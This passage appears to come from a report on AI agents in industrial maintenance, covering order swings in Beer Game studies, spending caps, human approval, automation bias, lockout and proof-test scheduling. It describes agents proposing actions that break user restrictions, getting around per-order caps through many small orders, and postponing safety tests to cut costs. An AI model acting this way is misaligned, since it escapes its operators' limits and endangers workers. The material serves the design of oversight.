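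With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders varied little between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's varied most. The variation also grew over the weeks. An agent that orders slightly too much in week 3 has more stock in week 6, so it places a different order, which also affects its supplier. More experience of the game did not make the agents' orders more consistent.

Long and colleagues then held customer demand constant at four cases a week. The agents only had to keep ordering four cases, yet their orders still varied between runs, and this variation again increased up the supply chain and over time. Because demand never changed, the agents' own decisions must have caused the variation.

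A simplified model in the same paper shows how quickly small random choices can add up. Each company forecasts from the orders it receives, with a weight λ on the latest one, and sets its stock target at θ times the forecast plus a random error with variance σ². With customer demand fixed, the variance of the orders placed by company k is at least

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(k−1)), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

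If θ is 4, λ is 0.2 and σ² is 1, then Γ is about 3.3. The minimum variance is 2 for the retailer, 8.6 for the wholesaler, 31 for the distributor and 103 for the factory. Smoother forecasts alone can't eliminate agent bullwhip, because even if companies barely change their forecasts and Γ is close to 1, each company still adds its own error and the total keeps growing.

### Votes, spending caps and training

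An agent can give a slightly different answer each time it is asked the same question. Long and colleagues tried to reduce this variation by asking for each order 10 and then 100 times and using the most common answer, but the orders still varied widely between runs. Using the median gave similar results.

They conclude that the agents follow a poor ordering policy, for example by overreacting to backlogs and ignoring beer already on its way. But a poor policy applied consistently would produce the same poor orders in every run, so some randomness must remain and then grow. The simplified model doesn't fully explain the result either, because cutting the random variance to a tenth would also cut its minimum to a tenth. Perhaps the agents switch abruptly between modest and very large orders, so a difference of one case can trigger a very large order.

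A spending cap worked better. Each agent received a fixed budget, and the software blocked orders that exceeded it. In 20-week games, the cap cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for the older GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. It saved only 3% for the model listed as Qwen, because that model seldom placed extreme orders in those games. But in 25-week games, a cap cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%, and reduced variation from 26% to 12%.

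Rewording the instructions had mixed effects. When the researchers asked agents to minimize a weighted average of backlog and storage costs instead of total costs, costs fell by 44% for GPT-4o mini but rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and by 70% for the Qwen model. The researchers nevertheless describe the effect on advanced models as negligible. A plant that changes its agent's instructions should therefore test the agent again over many runs.

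Training the model specifically for ordering helped most. The training software runs a group of simulated games and compares each order with those the same company placed in the same week of the other games. It then adjusts the model to make the orders that led to lower costs more likely. One model learns from all four companies, and a separate copy places each company's orders using only local information.

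This reduced Qwen-3 4B's average cost from $1,585 to $952, its worst cost from $2,847 to $1,353, and its variation from 26% to 13%. The training games used random demand averaging 5 to 20 cases a week, so the model had not just memorized the standard jump in demand from four to eight.

Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each company, using only that company's costs. The models still placed extreme orders, and the average cost was higher than without training. The researchers attribute this to the lack of system-wide cost information. But the reported version of the successful training also scored each order by the later costs of the company that placed it. The clearer difference is that the successful training taught one model from all four companies' decisions.

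Since the training took place in a simulator, a software vendor could in principle train the model without any company's confidential data. But in the test, the trained model ran all four companies. A real supplier can't choose its customers' software, and the results don't show how the model would perform with customers whose orders are erratic.

### A stronger agent in one company

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (April 2026), Jiang, Hong and colleagues found that chains with a mixture of agents behave differently. They ran each version of a 20-week Beer Game 32 times, with customers buying a random number of cases between 0 and 8. Some chains used only the simpler models GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3, others used only the stronger GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, and the rest combined one stronger model with three simpler ones.

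All the chains produced a bullwhip effect, and all the agents gave too little weight to orders already on their way, as people do. Using a stronger model as the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer lowered that company's costs but raised the total for the chain. So a purchasing agent can look successful in its company's accounts while making suppliers' work harder.

The agents' orders varied much less than those of human teams in two earlier experiments. The average order variance was between 29 and 58 for chains of a single model, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 for the human groups. A few extreme teams account for most of this gap. The medians were closer, at 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 and 31 for the human groups. The agents also differed most from the Georgia Tech students in the worst cases.

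Jiang and colleagues also tested an ordinary rule that adjusts its stock target to recent demand and counts deliveries on their way. It showed no statistically significant bullwhip effect. Such a rule also places the same orders every time it is given the same demand. A plant seems to have little reason to accept a language model's instability in routine reordering unless the model saves enough money to justify it.

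The two teams got different results on which data to share. In Jiang and colleagues' games, letting every agent see all four companies' stocks and backlogs made orders steadier for every combination of models. Long and colleagues found that sharing this data helped little and often made the swings worse, while showing agents the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%. The models and demand patterns differed between the studies, so a company would have to test which data help its own agents.

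### Spare parts and beer

In any supply chain for spare parts, as in the Beer Game, deliveries take time, each company sees only part of the chain, and orders already placed are easy to overlook. If several companies in such a chain use language-model agents, it is therefore reasonable to expect some agent bullwhip, with swings in orders growing from one supplier to the next. The size of the effect in the game is a poor guide to its size in practice.

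Beer sells every week, so a surplus of it would clear much sooner than a surplus of special bearings. The game also has one customer, one supplier at each stage and no cancellations, whereas a real distributor serves many plants and an agent can order from another dealer. No agent in these games received a failure prediction, so the results don't show how agents would react to many alerts arriving at once.

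The cost of a shortage differs even more between the game and a factory. In the game, a missing case costs twice as much per week as a stored one. In a factory, a bearing that costs perhaps $160 a year to store could prevent a $100,000 breakdown. A plant would naturally tell its agent to avoid shortages above all, which may make the swings worse. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave Beer Game agents different attitudes to risk. The bullwhip effect was strongest when the agents put avoiding shortages first and weakest when they balanced shortages against storage costs.

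A plant can hold more spares without causing swings in its orders, though. If it raises its stock of special bearings once, from two to three, it places one extra order and then replaces only what it uses. Orders swing when an agent raises its target stock after every alert and lowers it when the alert disappears.

### When a cap blocks a needed order

In the 25-week games, Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at twice the total customer demand. They could do this because they knew the demand in advance, whereas a plant manager doesn't know how many bearings will fail next year. The researchers warn that a loose cap offers little protection and that a tight one can prevent an agent from responding to a real shock.

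The 40 fans need two special bearings a year, so a cap at twice the expected demand would have cut the mistaken order from 38 bearings to four. But if a contaminated batch of grease damaged ten fans in the same month, the agent should order at least eight bearings on top of the two on the shelf. The cap would limit the order to four, and the remaining four fans would have to run on damaged bearings or stop.

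An annual cap can also fail without any unusual event. If false alerts in March use up the four bearings, the software will reject a correct order in September, unless the false alerts left enough unused spares on the shelf. A cap on each order doesn't run out, but an agent can get around it by placing many small orders. A plant could limit both the size of each order and the number of bearings on order at any time, and restore the allowance when it cancels an order.

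At $800 each, 125 unneeded bearings cost as much as one seized fan. This is a reason to set a high cap for critical parts and to stop the agent from treating a blocked order as closed. The software can let the agent buy up to the cap immediately, keep the repair marked as short of parts, and send the rest of the order to a named buyer with a deadline before the predicted failure. The buyer can then ask a technician whether ten fans are really failing or the model's prediction is wrong.

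## Human confirmation before physical action

Human confirmation means that a named person has to approve an agent's decision before it takes effect. How well this protects against a wrong work order or purchase depends on what the person is approving and what they can see.

### Three approvals behind one button

A single click on "approve" can stand for three separate judgements.

| Question | Who can answer it | What they need |
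|---|---|---|
| Is the diagnosis right? | A reliability engineer or technician | Raw readings, the repair history, a second measurement |
| Should the job or order go ahead? | A planner or buyer | Costs, stock, the production schedule, other urgent jobs |
| Is the machine safe to touch? | The technician who will do the work | A test at the machine, just before she starts |

Whether a repair is needed, when to do it and whether it is safe to start are separate questions. A fan's bearing may be failing, and the planner may still be right to wait for Sunday's production stop. The repair may also be needed and scheduled for today, but unsafe to start because the fan still has power.

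If one approval covers all three questions, an engineer who confirms the diagnosis may release the job without meaning to, and a technician who reads "approved" may assume that operators have switched the fan off. Maldeniya recommends keeping the evidence, unresolved constraints and approval status visible until someone releases the work. A work order could have one field for the person who confirmed the fault and another for the person who released the job. It should have no field that lets software mark the fan as safe to touch.

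### Lockout and permits

Lockout means physically locking a machine's energy supply in the off position so that nobody can restart the machine during a repair. The US workplace safety agency fixes the order of the steps in OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*. For the fan, they could look like this:

1. **Prepare.** The technician finds out which kinds of energy could hurt her, here the motor's electricity and the draught that can turn the blades.
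2. **Shut down.** She stops the fan in the normal way.
3. **Isolate.** She opens the switch that disconnects the motor from its supply.
4. **Lock.** She puts her own lock, marked with her name, on that switch.
5. **Remove stored energy.** She blocks the blades and waits for any charge left in the motor's electronics to drain.
6. **Verify.** She presses the fan's start button and measures the voltage at the motor before she touches anything.

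When she finishes, she checks that the fan is complete and that no tools remain inside. Then she removes her lock and tells the operators.

A software agent that sends a stop command has completed only the shutdown step of a lockout. Under OSHA's definitions, push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices don't isolate a machine, and the network that carried the stop command could also carry a start command. OSHA allows only the employees who do the work to apply the locks, so a planner can't do it for them. In a group lockout, OSHA requires that the workers be able to verify the isolation themselves.

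The technician has to verify the lockout at the machine because a record shows only what someone intended or last reported. Suppose operators have locked off the exhaust fan, F-0321, but she is standing at the supply fan, F-0312. If she presses its start button, it runs, and she discovers the mix-up before she opens anything. She also measures the voltage, because a thermostat could keep a fan from starting even when it has power. If dangerous energy can build up again during the job, OSHA requires her to keep checking.

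For more dangerous jobs, such as welding or cutting into pipes that carry hazardous substances, plants add a permit to work. According to *Why are permit to work systems important?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a permit states exactly what work is to be done, when, and which parts are safe. Under the procedure in Healthy Working Lives' *Permit to work*, a responsible person issues the permit for a limited time, and the workers sign to show that they understand its conditions. If the job runs late, they need an extension. Both sides sign when the workers hand the equipment back, and the permit is cancelled once the area is safe.

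HSE stresses that issuing a permit doesn't by itself make a job safe. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists wrong information on the permit and failure to isolate the plant among the possible causes of a major accident. HSE also warns that requests for permits can pile up at the start of a shift. An agent that schedules 15 correct jobs for 7 a.m. would cause such a backlog, so a factory should limit how many permits its agent can request for any one hour.

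### How many errors approval removes

Lockout protects the technician even if the alert was false, but preventing the unnecessary job depends on whoever reviews the agent's proposals. If a share w of the proposals is wrong and reviewers catch a share d of those, then a share w(1 − d) of all proposals is wrong but approved.

Suppose an agent proposes 200 work orders a month and 10% are wrong. Reviewers who catch 70% of the errors stop 14 of the 20 wrong orders and let six through, which is 3% of all proposals. If they catch only 20%, they let 16 wrong orders through.

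The formula leaves out correct proposals that reviewers reject. Let g be the share of correct proposals they reject, A the cost of letting a wrong one through and B the cost of rejecting a correct one. Review is worthwhile if

w·d·A > (1 − w)·g·B + the cost of the reviewer's time

In the earlier fan example, a needless repair wasted $2,300 on average and a missed one lost $4,000. Suppose 10% of proposals are wrong (w), and reviewers catch 70% of those (d) but reject 5% of the good ones (g). Review then saves $161 per proposal and loses $180, a net loss of $19 before counting anyone's time. If a wrong proposal instead means $30,400 of bearings that the plant can't return, the same review saves $2,128 per proposal. Approval is therefore worth most for large or irreversible decisions. It also costs less if a doubtful reviewer can ask for another measurement instead of rejecting the job.

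The evidence on the reviewer's screen limits d, however careful she is. Suppose faulty sensors caused eight of the 20 wrong work orders. If the reviewer sees only graphs from those sensors, she will probably miss all eight, which would limit d to 60% even if she caught every other error. A second reviewer looking at the same graphs wouldn't help. If she sees only the agent's summary, she will also miss most wrong machine numbers, because a summary about F-0321 looks just as plausible as one about F-0312.

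Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the evidence available to reviewers matters. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions an AI agent proposed in e-mail, document and purchasing tasks. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows it contains raw invoice data.

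| What reviewers saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of linking the steps is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer wrong approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either version of the full evidence. The reviewers were probably more alert than a planner would be, because half of the proposals they saw were bad.

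A purchase order for the wrong fan can look harmless, so the buyer needs to see the original alert, machine record and parts list together, rather than the agent's account of them.

Anthropic follows a similar principle in Claude Code, its programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a software reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A maintenance system could likewise show an engineer the readings first and the agent's diagnosis only after she has formed her own view.

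### Why reviewers follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with software that diagnosed faults and recommended remedies. Participants checked too little of the information they needed to verify the diagnoses, and those who followed a wrong one had checked especially little. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked more, so a plant could include wrong diagnoses in its own training.

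Professional experience doesn't always protect against the bias. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested pilots who had to choose an airport for a diverted flight. In one scenario, the software recommended Hanover, which was running out of capacity. Six of the eight pilots who received the recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI support. With two other forms of AI support, the counts were four of eight and three of eight.

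Other studies found less bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed clear automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, perhaps because there were too few cases to detect a difference. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the software was right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Evidence of bias was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their own work than among paid online workers judging matters in which they had no stake.

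Maintenance planners have a stake in the result, but they may have only a minute to review each proposal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing AI suggestions for labelling data were less likely to correct an error when the correction took extra effort. Planners who can approve with one click but must fill in a form to reject are likewise more likely to let an error through. *FlowExtract* (2026), a paper on maintenance flowcharts, recommends that software extract only what it can identify reliably and let experts add the rest. An agent could leave the machine number blank when it is unsure, because a planner is more likely to notice an empty field than a wrong digit.

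Industrial experiments have mostly put people in the role of a control-room operator, not a maintenance planner. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), four groups of 23 participants, mostly engineering students, responded to alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant, each group with a different level of support. A plant therefore has to measure d, the share of errors caught, for its own reviewers. It could mix 40 draft work orders with known errors into the normal queue and block them from reaching a technician. If reviewers catch 28, the estimate is 70%, although the true rate could be from about 53% to 83%.

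### Too many requests

The largest figures on approving agents' actions come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to act, up from 93% in the company's earlier article, and rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests may be safe. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

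Anthropic therefore also tested whether people notice danger, by showing each of 1,053 paid testers one planted request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, though part of this decline may be because testers who click without reading get through more requests. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing these requests with automatic review. If a plant's reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, about 17 of the 20 wrong work orders would go ahead.

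People who see many false alarms also stop responding to some true ones. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding task interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. In the earlier plant with 1,000 machines, 27% of the alerts were correct. If technicians responded to a random 27% of the alerts, they would reach about five of the 18 failing machines that had triggered one. They could do better by checking the evidence behind each alert, but only if they had time.

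In a real plant, ignoring alarms can become routine. In September 1998, explosions that involved no AI agent killed two people at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, operators there had routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident.

A control-room operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes on average, according to the industry standard ISA-18.2 and the guide EEMUA 191, as summarised in IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021). More than two alarms in ten minutes is considered poor, and more than ten is considered a flood. The target is based on the roughly ten minutes an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. Longford's everyday rate works out at 2.1 to 2.8 alarms every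 ten minutes.

A maintenance agent may stay well below these limits. The plant with 1,000 machines gets 67 alerts in 30 days, or about two a day. But if the model's 5% false-alert rate is per day instead of per month, it produces about 49 false alerts a day, close to the guideline's limit of 48 alarms per person in an eight-hour shift. If the work order, parts reservation, purchase and schedule each need separate approval, the planner gets 196 requests in a shift, or about four every ten minutes.

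The comparison is only approximate. The limits apply to large process plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. An alarm may need a response within minutes, while a maintenance alert often leaves days, so a planner can review several at once. But requests sent to a control-room operator add to the existing alarm load. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that only about a third of 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals met the target during normal operation.

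Requests can also arrive in bursts that an average doesn't show. The faulty model update raised alerts on all 40 fans at once, and 40 separate requests would have overwhelmed reviewers, so the software should combine such alerts into one message. It should handle repeated alerts from a few machines similarly. HPOG describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms caused 85% of all alarm activity, and one went off 921 times in a week. Repairing the sensor behind such an alarm helps more than adding another reviewer.

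### Which decisions need a person

A plant can use approval in several ways.

| Design | When a person decides | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Before every job and order | Attention falls as requests pile up | Experiments on office and programming tasks |
| Approve by consequence | Before costly or irreversible steps | Someone has to classify the steps correctly | One experiment on a related design |
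| Approve by exception | When a software check flags a problem | Nobody sees what the check misses | Experiments on office and programming tasks |
| Measure first | After a separate reading of the machine | Readings take time and can be wrong | Not tested in these experiments |

Requiring approval according to an action's consequences did worse than requiring it for every action in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on a software reviewer, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading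 private data.

The group that set rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the software reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133. Blocking the other 15 would have raised the share blocked only to about 46%, so automatic permission explains little of the difference. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't isolate the cause.

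A plant can write firmer rules than these participants did. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes blocking forbidden actions first, then allowing low-risk ones, and sending only the rest to a person. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. A plant shouldn't relax such rules just because a planner has approved the last 50 requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference.

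Approval by exception has done better in tests, if the software check is good. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%). The testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the rate to 89.6%. However, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. Hossain and colleagues also tested a check that traces where the agent's files came from, which found 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, including those with missing evidence, it cut the share of harmful actions carried out by one agent from 43.3% to 5.0%. A factory version could stop a work order whose machine number doesn't match the alert, but it couldn't detect that a matching alert came from a loose sensor.

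A second measurement can reveal the loose sensor. Suppose a technician takes a handheld vibration reading after each of the 67 alerts in the earlier plant. If the readings confirm 90% of the real faults and wrongly confirm 10% of the false ones, about 21 jobs remain, and about 16 of them are needed. The share of jobs that are needed rises from 27% to 77%.

The reading also comes back normal for about two failing machines. If every machine had the fan's costs, the plant would save about $220,000 on needless jobs and lose about $153,000 through the missed repairs, before paying for the readings. If the reading missed more than about one in seven failing machines, the plant would do better by carrying out all 67 jobs. The plant should therefore keep the alert open after a normal reading and take another reading a few days later. These figures also assume that the handheld meter and the original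 sensor make independent errors, which is more likely if the technician doesn't reuse the same loose mount.

Combining the designs makes sense for the fan. The agent could reserve a spare bearing immediately, a technician could check the vibration, and the planner could decide on the job after seeing both readings. Lockout would follow their approval.

### The case against asking people

Waiting for approval can allow the breakdown that the alert predicted. In the earlier example, fan 23 would seize in 22 days and a rush order took 21, so if a buyer waited two days to approve the order, the bearing would arrive too late. A plant can shorten the wait by letting the agent place a cancellable order while an engineer checks the diagnosis, and by passing unanswered requests to a second person. Maldeniya suggests measuring approval times and recording the causes of delay, which would show whether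 reviewers or missing parts are holding up repairs.

If software makes every diagnosis, engineers may also lose the skill that their approval depends on. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators to handle the unusual cases while taking away their everyday practice. A plant could keep the approval step and have engineers diagnose some alerts before they see the agent's answer. This would keep them in practice and help the plant measure how often they catch an error.

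The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. A planner who has a minute, a short summary and a manager who complains about every delay can't properly judge a proposal, yet his name is on the work order if someone gets hurt. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* makes a similar criticism of approvals in programming. If a plant can't give reviewers enough time, independent evidence and the right to refuse without penalty, it should stop counting their approval as a safeguard. It could instead restrict what the agent may do, or hire more reviewers.

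People can supervise an agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong if its task takes an hour and someone is watching. Some supporters of more autonomy favor this approach, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. But a purchase order takes a second, which is too fast to interrupt, and the agent may place it at 3 a.m. while the planner is asleep.

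Anthropic's results are the strongest evidence for software review, because its software reviewer's performance did not decline in longer sessions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A factory can also send someone to the machine, which is better than relying on a tired person at a screen.

### Alerts that were never raised

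All these designs start with a proposal, but an agent can also cause harm by proposing nothing. In the plant with 1,000 machines, two of the 933 without an alert will fail within 30 days. Even a perfect reviewer of the 67 alerts won't see those two machines. The reviewer can also miss cancelled and postponed jobs if the software asks for approval only when it creates a job.

If technicians inspected 20 of the 933 machines at random each month, they would have about a 4% chance of including one of the two missed failures. They would do better to choose machines that have missing or constant sensor readings, have predictions just below the threshold, would be expensive if they failed, or haven't been visited recently. An operator who hears a rattle should also be able to create a work order that the agent can't cancel.

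Unanswered requests can hide missed repairs too, so the record should distinguish "rejected" from "not reviewed". A planner could then get a short weekly list of unanswered requests, cancelled repairs and machines without valid readings, and decide which machines a technician should visit.

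## Protection that does not depend on the prediction

A model will miss some failures, and when it does, the reviewer has no alert to check. A plant therefore needs protection that works even when the model, the agent and the reviewer are all wrong. Safety functions can provide it. These are devices or circuits that bring a machine to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises.

If a paint booth's exhaust fan stops while someone is spraying, solvent vapour can build up until a spark ignites it. An airflow switch in the duct guards against this. When the flow drops too low, a simple circuit cuts off the paint supply and any electrical equipment that could spark. It does so whether the bearing seized, a belt snapped or someone closed a damper, and whether the model had predicted a 70% or a 1% risk of failure.

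The safe state here is a booth where nobody can spray. An agent with a general rule to stop any machine that looks unhealthy could stop the fan and create the hazard itself.

### Why safety functions stay separate

According to HSE's *Functional safety*, engineers normally design ordinary control systems for flexible, complex operation and maximum production rather than to prevent accidents, yet accidents often result from the failure of these systems. Engineers also change production software often, and each change can introduce an error. The airflow circuit can stay unchanged for years and is simple enough for one person to check completely.

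Separation also lets a plant estimate its accident rate by multiplying how often the initial failure occurs by the probability that the safety function fails to respond. Suppose the airflow in a spray booth fails during spraying once every ten years on average, and the safety function fails to respond one time in a hundred. The accident rate is then 1/10 × 1/100, or one per 1,000 years on average, which is a 0.1% chance in any given year. A company with 50 such booths should expect an accident about every 20 years.

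The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose the plant saves money by using one airflow sensor for both the prediction model and the safety function. If the sensor freezes at a normal reading, the model misses the failing fan and the safety function can't respond when the fan stops. If the sensor is frozen in one out of ten dangerous conditions, the safety function fails in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9% of cases, and the plant can expect an accident every 92 years.

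HSE's *Control systems* recommends physical separation, different technologies, and independent maintenance and test procedures to prevent such shared failures. Independent maintenance is the easiest of these to overlook. A plant can install separate sensors and wiring but still let one agent schedule maintenance for both the fan and the switch that protects people when the fan fails.

A simple monitor can also check complex software. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes that cars have a monitor that engineers can verify, which would detect failures of an AI component and trigger a safe state. A factory could use a small program to block any change that moves a safety test past its due date. This program couldn't replace the airflow switch, because when the agent misses a failure, there may be no work order for the program to check.

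A safety function protects only against the condition it measures. The airflow switch doesn't protect a technician who opens the wrong fan, and it doesn't save the plant the cost of a seized bearing. It can also trip when nothing is wrong. If false trips stop the booth every week, someone may be tempted to bypass the switch, so the plant should repair their cause promptly.

### How postponed tests weaken protection

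An airflow switch stuck in the "normal" position looks the same as a working one until the fan stops. Technicians find such hidden faults with a proof test. For the booth, they could shut off the paint by hand, stop the fan and check that the switch triggers the circuit. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the probability of a hidden failure grows until someone finds and repairs it.

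For a single device, Control Global's *SIS* gives this approximation:

average failure probability = undetected failure rate × test interval / 2

Dividing by two gives the average probability over the test interval. If the switch develops 0.02 hidden failures a year and technicians test it yearly, the probability that it has failed rises from zero just after a test to about 2% just before the next one, and averages 1%. If they test it every three years, the probability rises to about 6% and averages 3%, which triples the expected accident rate from one per 1,000 years to one per 333.

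An agent can also make dangerous conditions more frequent. If missed repairs cause the airflow to fail every five years instead of every ten, and the agent extends the test interval to three years, the plant can expect an accident every 167 years.

Engineers usually classify safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, which depends partly on the average failure probability. *Proof Testing* (Green, 2016) gives the range for SIL 1 as 0.01 to just under 0.1, for functions that rarely have to act. Both 0.01 and 0.03 fall within this range, so a plant that checks only the level would overlook the tripled accident rate.

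Postponing the test can look profitable. Suppose each test costs $2,000 in labour and lost production. Testing every three years instead of yearly saves $1,333 a year and adds 0.002 accidents a year. A cost-minimizing agent would choose the longer interval if it valued an accident at less than about $667,000. It could set the value that low if its data included the price of the booth but no value for the painter's life. The plant's staff are unlikely to discover the error from experience, because even with the longer interval the plant has about a 91% chance of going 30 years without an accident.

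A test done on time can still be incomplete. HSE has found that periodic tests sometimes miss hidden failures, for example because technicians can't test some parts while the process is running. Suppose the yearly test finds 80% of the switch's possible faults, and the other 20% stay hidden until the plant replaces the switch after ten years. The average failure probability is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.028, almost as high as with complete tests every three years. An agent that replaces the full test with a quicker one can therefore do nearly as much harm as one that postpones it.

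The approximation also assumes a constant failure rate. *Reliability modeling subsea SIS partial testing subject to delayed restoration* instead models parts whose failure rate increases as they degrade. If the rate grows in proportion to the part's age and the part is replaced at each test, tripling the test interval makes the average failure probability about nine times as high.

### Jobs an agent should be unable to postpone

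An agent can be free to move most bearing replacements, but it should have no power to postpone these jobs past their due dates:

- proof tests of safety functions, and repairs of any faults they reveal
- calibration of the sensors that safety functions use
- refitting guards and restoring safety functions that someone has bypassed
- inspections and replacements for which engineers have set a fixed limit because a failure could injure someone

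The agent can still choose a convenient date before the deadline. *Is it possible to extend proof test intervals*, from the safety consultancy exida, gives a rule of thumb that a plant should exceed the interval by no more than 10%, or about five weeks for a yearly test. The plant has to count from the last completed test, because an agent that counts from the last planned date could add another five weeks every time.

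An instruction in a language model's prompt is not enough to stop the agent from postponing a booth's safety test. The maintenance system should reject the postponement, and the agent's account should not have permission to edit the test interval, remove the job's safety label or mark the test as complete. The agent can also delay the test indirectly by sending the only qualified technician elsewhere, so the plant needs to reserve that technician's time. If the deadline passes without a test, the booth should stay out of use until technicians complete it or an engineer approves a documented extension.

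According to Process Engineering's *Optimising the proof test burden*, proof tests add significantly to shutdown time and maintenance work, both of which operators want to reduce. HSE notes that some tests would also expose workers to hazardous pressure or toxic materials, and a technician can forget to reconnect the switch afterwards. So there can be good reasons to test less often. exida recommends that the site team review the design, the calculations, the failure history and the consequences of a failure, and that an independent third party check the result. An agent could collect the failure history for that review, but engineers should decide whether to extend the interval.

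### What CISA and its partners advise

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It is guidance for operators of critical infrastructure on AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment.

The guidance includes a fictional assessment of predictive maintenance for an industrial generator. The operator wants to detect failures 30 days in advance, reduce downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the assessment lists is that the operator could replace equipment too early if the AI performs badly. It omits missed failures, repairs that damage the generator and injuries to technicians, although the guidance discusses missed detections and safety risks elsewhere. Postponing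 safety tests would also help the operator meet the downtime and cost targets. An operator who copies this example should add the missing risks and count overdue safety tests alongside the savings.

CISA and its partners also warn that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Yet they list optimizing maintenance schedules as something language models and agents can help with. Changing a schedule that contains proof tests is both maintenance optimization and a safety decision, because moving a test from March to September changes the probability that a safety function will work in June. A plant can resolve this conflict by keeping proof tests out of the schedule the agent is allowed to change.

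To protect control networks, the agencies recommend pushing data out of them to the AI system, and using one-way transfer when the data go to business networks. The model can then receive the fan's readings, but neither it nor an attacker who has taken it over has a permanent connection for sending commands to the fan. This wouldn't stop a wrong work order, because a technician can carry it to the machine on paper.

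The agencies also ask operators to find out how often the system raises false alerts and misses failures, and to compare the false alerts with the base rate of true ones. Their generator example doesn't include this calculation. If a generator fails once in ten years on average, it has about a 0.8% chance of failing in any 30 days. With the earlier detection rate of 90% and false-alert rate of 5%, only about 13% of the alerts would be right. That would be hard to reconcile with the example's requirement that false alarms be rare.

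Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI operation, for example when the system's performance falls too low. For a maintenance agent, this means going back to scheduling maintenance by calendar and ordering parts by stock level. A plant can't do this if it has deleted its old schedule, sold its spare bearings and lost the planner who knew the machines. Plants could practise the switch by running one line without the agent for a week each year.

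The guidance also recommends giving the AI system its own identity in the logs, so that its work orders don't appear under a planner's name. All of the guidance is voluntary.

### Staged release

CISA and its partners recommend testing AI on dedicated test equipment first, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the plant. A factory can extend this sequence by giving the agent authority in stages. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

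| Stage | What the agent may do | When to extend its authority | When to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
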